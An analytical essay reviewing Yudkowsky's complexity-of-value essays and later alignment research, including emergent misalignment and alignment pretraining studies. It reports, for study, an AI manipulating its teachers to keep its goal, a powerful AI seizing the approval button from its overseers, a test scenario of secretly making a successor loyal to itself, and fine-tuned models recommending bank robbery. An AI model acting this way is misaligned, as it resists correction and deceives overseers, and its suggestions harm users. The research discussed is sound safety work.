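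Yudkowsky thinks this was obvious in hindsight. The biologists began with a picture of nature in harmony and looked for a mechanism that would produce it, without asking what else the same mechanism might produce.

Yudkowsky slightly simplifies the result. Wade's 1976 paper attributes the differences in group size partly to cannibalism, but also to changes in fertility, development time and body weight, so reduced breeding may have played some part. Group selection also works better in laboratories than the essay's scornful tone suggests. Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the experiments and found that it had been effective in every one, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. But the cannibalism is enough to support Yudkowsky's point. The criterion was as simple as "fewer adults", and trained biologists had thought hard about what would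 satisfy it, yet hardly any of them would have welcomed the result. This is a reason to distrust optimistic forecasts of what a simple goal would lead to. The beetle experiment doesn't show whether human values are themselves complicated.

### What ten bits can do

Yudkowsky closes by arguing that fitting human morality into a simple utility function is as hopeless as compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so ten bits can form only 2^10 = 1,024 different messages. Any program that turns those messages back into files can produce at most 1,024 files. There are vastly more large files than that, so almost none of them can be recovered from 10 bits.

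However, some large files can be described very briefly, such as one that contains only zeros. You can't learn by counting files whether human morality is more like that file or a photograph of a crowd. The evolutionary account is the reason to think it's more like the photograph, so the comparison does more to illustrate the argument than to strengthen it.

It also matters where the complexity is. A ten-bit message can retrieve an enormous file if the receiving computer already has a copy and the message is the file's catalogue number.

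### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

Yudkowsky spends most of his essay on complexity, which few moral philosophers have proposed as the only good. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply his argument to more popular theories. They imagine a genie who will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie is immensely powerful and takes every principle literally. Muehlhauser and Helm think a sufficiently advanced AI would have both properties, and they ask what it would do with various goals.

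| The machine's goal | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience |
| Minimize human suffering | Kill everybody painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground |
| Obey rules such as "do not harm humans" | Find ways around the rules, or follow a definition of "harm" that misses what people meant |
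| Follow principles learned from examples | Pick up an accidental pattern in the examples and apply it to new situations |

Human desires conflict, both within one person and between people. A machine built to satisfy desires could therefore do so more easily by rewiring people to want different things than by building a world that meets all the desires they already have.

These outcomes depend heavily on how powerful the machine is and how literally it pursues its goal. A weak machine with a bad goal would be a nuisance, but somebody could switch it off. Muehlhauser and Helm count our dislike of the tiny blissful minds as evidence that we value more than pleasure, but a committed hedonist could approve of that future. They admit that they haven't shown that every moral theory fails. They list more than a dozen that they had no space to examine, including Kantian ethics and virtue ethics,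 and invite readers to try these.

They then turn to psychology for firmer evidence. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. This is good evidence that people can't just write down what they want and why, though someone with a single hidden motive could be just as mistaken about it. The brain research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite is more relevant to how many values people have. It suggests that the brain has one system that repeats whatever worked before and another that works towards goals, and that the brain sometimes values a thing by combining separate values for its properties.

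### Could the right morality be simpler than we are?

The correct morality might be simple even if the brain contains many values. Ord's hedonism is one such view, and Yudkowsky's evidence about what people want doesn't refute it. In the essay, Yudkowsky calls the complexity of human morality a known fact "so far as descriptive theories of morality are concerned", which leaves open what people ought to value.

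Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, raised a version of the problem that doesn't require any moral truth beyond human minds. He suggested that our real values may be the ones we would endorse after long reflection, and that many of our present desires may be habits we would discard. Similarly, a reader of *Fake Utility Functions* had found that when he tried to reduce his morality to a few explicit values and they didn't match, he often decided that his actual morality needed to change. Muehlhauser and Helm also allow that values might become simpler on reflection, and wonder whether anyone who could choose their preferences would still want ice cream regularly.

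Another LessWrong user asked Dai whether he would give up boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent shape him too much. Dai said he might, because when he thought about these for long enough, he couldn't see why he should keep them. Others may well feel differently, and some values seem likely to survive because the people who have them want to keep them. For example, someone who loves their children wouldn't choose to stop just to make their values simpler.

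A better reply is that simple theories get more complicated when someone has to program them. A utilitarian AI would need to know whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether a program feels more pleasure when it stores a larger number. Utilitarians haven't agreed on the answers, and a wrong one could lead to a very different future. Dai answered that nobody had much reason to work out such details until recently, and that a precise version of utilitarianism might still be much shorter than a description of all the values evolution gave us. He may be right, but this is a hope for future philosophy and doesn't support people who think they already have the formula.

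### Short instructions that point to complex values

A more practical objection is that an AI's instructions can be short if they refer to something complicated, as the number in the catalogue does. "Do what we would want on reflection" is seven words long. Yudkowsky had proposed almost exactly this three years before his essay, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted the first very powerful AI to act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be.

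Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. If Fred knew the facts, he would want box B.

To work this out in harder cases, the AI needs a lot of information about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and a procedure for inferring his wishes from it. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "something complicated" and warns that naming it doesn't create it. You could give the same name to a procedure in which the AI imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

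So the complexity is still there, in Fred's brain and in the method for reading it, but the programmers don't have to type it in. *Complexity of value*, a wiki article that Yudkowsky later edited, allows for this by limiting the thesis to an AI that has to do right "without further looking at humans" once its builders have finished. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it rules out much less. It is an argument against trying to write down the final goal, and it leaves open whether an AI could learn what people value.

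In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, one reader thought that an AI would need only the goal of interpreting instructions correctly, since it would then ask questions whenever it was unsure, as a sensible employee does. Others replied that interpreting a request properly requires a model of the speaker's whole mind, which is even more complicated than morality, and that an AI could understand morality perfectly without being motivated to act on it. The first objection isn't very damaging, because a powerful AI would probably learn about human minds anyway. The second is more serious, because somebody has to make the AI care about following an instruction, however short it is.

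An AI that is still learning its goals poses a further difficulty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains that an agent that acts on its current values while people teach it new ones may have a reason to manipulate the teaching. For example, an AI might want to build bridges but expect that goal to change if its programmers say they prefer ferries. It could keep its goal by steering the conversation away from ferries. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that wouldn't have this motive, so the problem doesn't prove that learning must fail.

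### Complex values and simple futures

In 2010 Dai made a different objection. He accepted that human values are complex, but denied that a future based on them must be complex too. He imagined an alien with all the values of an ordinary human and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. As long as it couldn't do this, the alien would seem much like anyone else. If it passed its values on to a superintelligence, the universe would become very monotonous.

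Dai thought that humans might resemble the alien a little, because a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most of our desires and perhaps only a few would still benefit from more. Suppose someone's desires for good food and close friendships are worth at most 100 points each, while each planet of happy people is worth one point. With a billion planets, food and friendship would contribute at most 200 points out of about a billion, or 0.00002 percent. Programmers could leave them out with almost no loss by that person's standards, and could perhaps write the remaining values by hand.

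The calculation works only because it adds the values together. If the person thinks happiness is worthless without freedom, then freedom multiplies the total, and leaving it out could reduce a billion points to zero. One reader argued that assuming our values just add up already treats them as simple, because some values govern how others should combine. Yudkowsky's example of beautiful pictures with no one to see them fits this argument, since he gives them no partial credit for their beauty.

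Dai had anticipated the problem and said that any value that interacts with the others this way would have to stay in. He also hesitated before posting his argument, in case somebody used it as an excuse to keep their One Great Moral Principle.

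## What did the essays contribute to AI alignment, and do they hold for language models?

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky replies to a proposal he had often heard, that if human values are too complicated to write down, perhaps a machine could learn them as children do, by growing up among kind people.

The title comes from a science fiction show that someone described to Yudkowsky at a convention. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize and fly through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off the bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery it is connected to.

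Yudkowsky compares words to levers that work machinery in the brain. People who read "apple" remember how apples look and taste because their brains already have the machinery for dealing with apples. Programmers who typed "apple is-a fruit" into a database gave the computer the lever without the machinery. The mistake is easy to make because people notice words, which come and go, but not the machinery, which is always there.

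A kind upbringing works on children because evolution gave them built-in responses to how other people treat them, such as returning kindness for kindness. A machine has no such responses unless its design includes them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would still have that goal after a childhood with loving parents.

These responses are also more complicated than they look. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs genes for the coat, while one that grows it only in cold weather also needs genes for sensing cold and for triggering the coat's growth in response. Explaining the coat by the weather alone leaves out this genetic machinery, which is the hardest part. Yudkowsky concludes that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming one to become nice if its parents are kind, so anyone who can't do the first can't do the second.

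What people learn also needn't resemble what they were exposed to. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a consistent grammar will turn it into a language with a consistent grammar. Yudkowsky thinks Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers because no known upbringing makes humans selfless.

In the comments, Robin Hanson agreed that treating a program like a child wouldn't be enough, but asked whether the grown AI would still depend on the environment people had raised it in. Yudkowsky said yes, but added that this would depend on "how you programmed the child AI to depend on the environment". His answer allows for a machine that gets most of its values from its surroundings, if somebody designs it to.

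Another reader found an exception to the rule about fur coats. It takes less machinery to multiply any two numbers than to multiply any two except 6 and 13. Similarly, one general ability to learn could produce many responses to different surroundings, without a separate mechanism for each. This objection is serious for language models, because their training programs are short compared with what the models learn from text.

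### Two essays about imagining minds

*Dreams of AI Design* argues that having a mind doesn't teach you how to build one, because you can't observe nearly all of what your brain does. If you hear that an AI will be "contemplative", you can predict its behaviour only by imagining yourself being contemplative, which doesn't help a programmer build it. A real explanation replaces the mental word with parts that aren't mental. For example, a chess program needs more than talk of "good moves". It needs something like a search tree, which works through possible moves and the replies to them. Yudkowsky advises investors to refuse anyone who can explain their AI only by pointing to humans. He also mocks people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. That criticism has held up badly, because today's language models are very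 large neural nets.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky says that "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" is a trick question. Humans all share one brain design, while "AI" can mean almost any other possible mind. There are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. He warns against claiming that all minds do something, or that none do, because each of these minds is a possible counterexample. He recommends asking how a particular mind works and what that causes it to do.

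We can't tell which minds people will build by counting the possible ones. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares some later uses of the counting argument to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems.

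The odds of a random draw depend on how you draw. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with an old puzzle, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method, unless somebody put in a lot of very specific information. That seems right, but the human writing used to train language models contains a lot of very specific information.

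The 2008 essay doesn't say that AIs will be random draws. Its advice also counts against the claim that all AIs will be hostile.

### What later writers took from the essays

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument almost unchanged, with a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of the trillion bits. It is part of Arbital's material on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The page adds that we can still ask what *most* minds would be like, and that if we dislike the answer, we may be able to find an exception.

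Later texts in the same tradition went further. One, quoted by Gyges, says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we find worthwhile. Another says that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, no matter how people train it. The size of the space of possible minds can't support this second claim by itself, because training selects one mind from that space.

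Yudkowsky returns to the Soviet example in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines a small child who gets caught every time he steals a cookie. The child learns "never steal" instead of "don't steal if you'll get caught", and keeps the rule for life. Yudkowsky replies, in what he calls a "facile answer", that the Soviets also believed in a human psychology without innate instincts, and failed when they tried to build new humans that way.

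*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), about the genie and the burning building, is probably the most widely used of the related essays. An animated version came out in 2023. In March 2026 LessWrong users were still linking to the essay in discussions of Claude's constitution, in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have.

The essays deserve only part of the credit for the move from writing values down to having machines learn them, because Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people want. But the complexity of value did become MIRI's standard reason for having machines learn values. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes MIRI's technical agenda, which says that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions even for a simple task. The agenda compares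 this to recognizing cats in photographs, which no programmer can write a rule for but a program can learn to do from examples.

The agenda also warns that an AI could work out what its makers intended without being motivated to do it. Its example, which recalls *Thou Art Godshatter*, is that people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't stop using contraceptives.

Researchers who have machines learn human values don't always define values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most gave no definition and relied on "preferences" instead. The reviewers worry that this reduces complicated ideas to choices between two options. Researchers don't have to list human values if machines learn them, so they can easily avoid asking what those values are.

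### Understanding values and acting on them

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, you want your mother to be safe, but you only wish for her to be farther from the centre of the building she is in. A wish-granter could satisfy that by throwing her out of a window. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, would not make this mistake if you asked it for a rescue plan, so some readers concluded that the essay had been wrong about AI.

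Barnett's argument is more careful than that. He says explicitly that MIRI never expected AIs to be unable to understand human values. He separates three things:

- An AI may understand human values, in the sense that the knowledge is somewhere inside it.
- People may have a function they can consult, which reliably tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
- An AI may care about those values and act on them.

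Barnett thinks that MIRI expected the second and third problems to be difficult, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the second because it can judge a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person. He doesn't claim that this solves the third problem. But he thinks MIRI should admit that alignment looks easier than it did, and that the complexity of value is now only a reason for AIs to learn values instead of having programmers write them in.

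Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that human values are a complicated thing to put there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be useful if someone could build the machine, but they wouldn't solve the problem that stops people from building it.

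In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that AI couldn't understand human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, and that its main example doesn't involve an AI. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting. He argued that if people have a reliable function for judging outcomes, an AI only needs to care about that function, which is simple to point to. Yudkowsky said the function must exist physically somewhere, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and that a powerful AI could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that people could supervise their AIs well enough to prevent this.

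The 2007 texts support Yudkowsky. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* says that a long but finite message would be enough to describe all your judgments, which is a claim about the message's length. An addendum to *Fake Utility Functions*, which the book left out, similarly limits that essay to explaining why simple utility functions fail.

The 2008 texts are more awkward for Yudkowsky. *Magical Categories* (2008) discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that builders then base a more powerful AI's values on what was learned. Yudkowsky said that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any machine that advanced would easily tell them from real smiles. Yudkowsky answered that a set of labelled examples can't settle what counts as a smile. There are 2^65,536 possible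 black-and-white 256-by-256-pixel images, and vastly more ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A huge number of those ways agree with all the examples.

Yudkowsky says the real problem is "one of communication", and that novices mistake it for the problem of forcing an AI with its own desires to do what you want. This sounds much more like Barnett's account than Yudkowsky's later one. Hibbard was also largely right about recognition, since a current language model can explain why nobody wants molecular smiley faces.

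*Magical Categories* ends with an AI that has learned exactly which expressions humans call smiles. While the AI is weak, it pleases its programmers, and once it is powerful, it wires their faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard also meant the concept to go into the AI's values, so Yudkowsky can fairly say that his essay was about preferences. But he explained the difficulty by arguing that examples don't determine a concept, and language models have made that problem look less serious.

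It also matters whether an AI learns human concepts before its goals are set. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp these concepts only when they were superintelligent or very nearly so, too late to use the knowledge in shaping their goals. Barnett quotes a MIRI researcher who concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early. Developers training a language model can build on concepts of honesty and kindness that it already has, whereas natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness directly because no animal had the concept.

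Another reader doubted that complexity made much difference to the argument. If nobody can influence an AI's goal, and it is effectively a random string of bits, then the chance of getting the goal we want is already hopeless at 100 bits, about one in 10^30. If people *can* influence the goal, the result depends on how well their methods work, and experiments on language models are better evidence of that than counting bits.

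### Bad advice and villains

Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user said they needed money fast and asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

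To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A reasoning model also became misaligned when they trained it with only a numerical reward for wrong answers. Some of the resulting models wrote about having a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

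*Detached Lever Fallacy* says that programmers would have to write the code for a sullen, resentful AI explicitly, and ridicules the idea that anyone would bother. Nobody at OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to act like a villain, yet training it on a few thousand bad answers was enough to make it do so. The model had apparently learned about such characters from its earlier training text, and the bad answers seem to have activated what it had already learned.

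That helps Barnett's case, because pointing to something complicated turned out to be easy. It also gives Yudkowsky a good example of a lever connected to machinery that its users hadn't noticed, since a model trained to give bad advice about cars also recommended bank robbery. The change is easy to reverse, too. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. This makes such models easier to repair, but it also suggests that their original good behaviour wasn't very firmly fixed. One commenter on Barnett's post had said that current models do care about our preferences in some sense, and that the real question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly.

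In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the villainous persona. They trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned. Models trained on good advice almost never gave misaligned answers. Strengthening a single feature in one of these well-behaved models raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent.

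The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible. They found many stories about villains, domination and characters who wanted to do harm. Training the models on these human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material had a clear effect. The effect evidently depended on whether the models were trained to give the villains' replies or only on text about villains. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a learner doesn't simply copy its surroundings, and that the result depends on how the learner responds to them.

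Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have argued more recently that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they support this with an analogy to evolution rather than a testable theory. The experiments give the critics some evidence, since models that go wrong mostly act like characters humans invented, not like anything resembling a paperclip maximizer. However, answers to short questions may not reveal much about what a far more capable system would pursue.

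### Can a machine have a good upbringing?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the proposal that Yudkowsky rejected. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions and behaved either badly or well.

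They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
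|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples also helped much more than removing bad ones. All four models then received the same further training to follow instructions and behave safely. When all were prompted afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

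This result is the clearest evidence against *Detached Lever Fallacy*. A machine's early reading affected its later behavior, though nobody had written code to make it respond to good examples by being good. Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson still applies, because the designers had chosen a system that learns to continue the text it reads. But that is a single general mechanism, whereas the essay said programmers would have to build an elaborate set of special responses.

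After the further training, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one first trained on ordinary text. Common sense about raising children would predict the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later.

The models were small, and the test measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would do when working on their own for hours. The researchers describe it as a measure of how a model *predicts* an AI assistant will behave. Yudkowsky would say this leaves out preferences. But when a language model acts as an assistant, it says what it predicts the assistant will say, so its predictions and preferences are harder to tell apart than those of the AIs he imagined in 2008. One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and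 doesn't have any.

Tice and colleagues also checked whether the good stories would protect a model against emergent misalignment, and found that they didn't.
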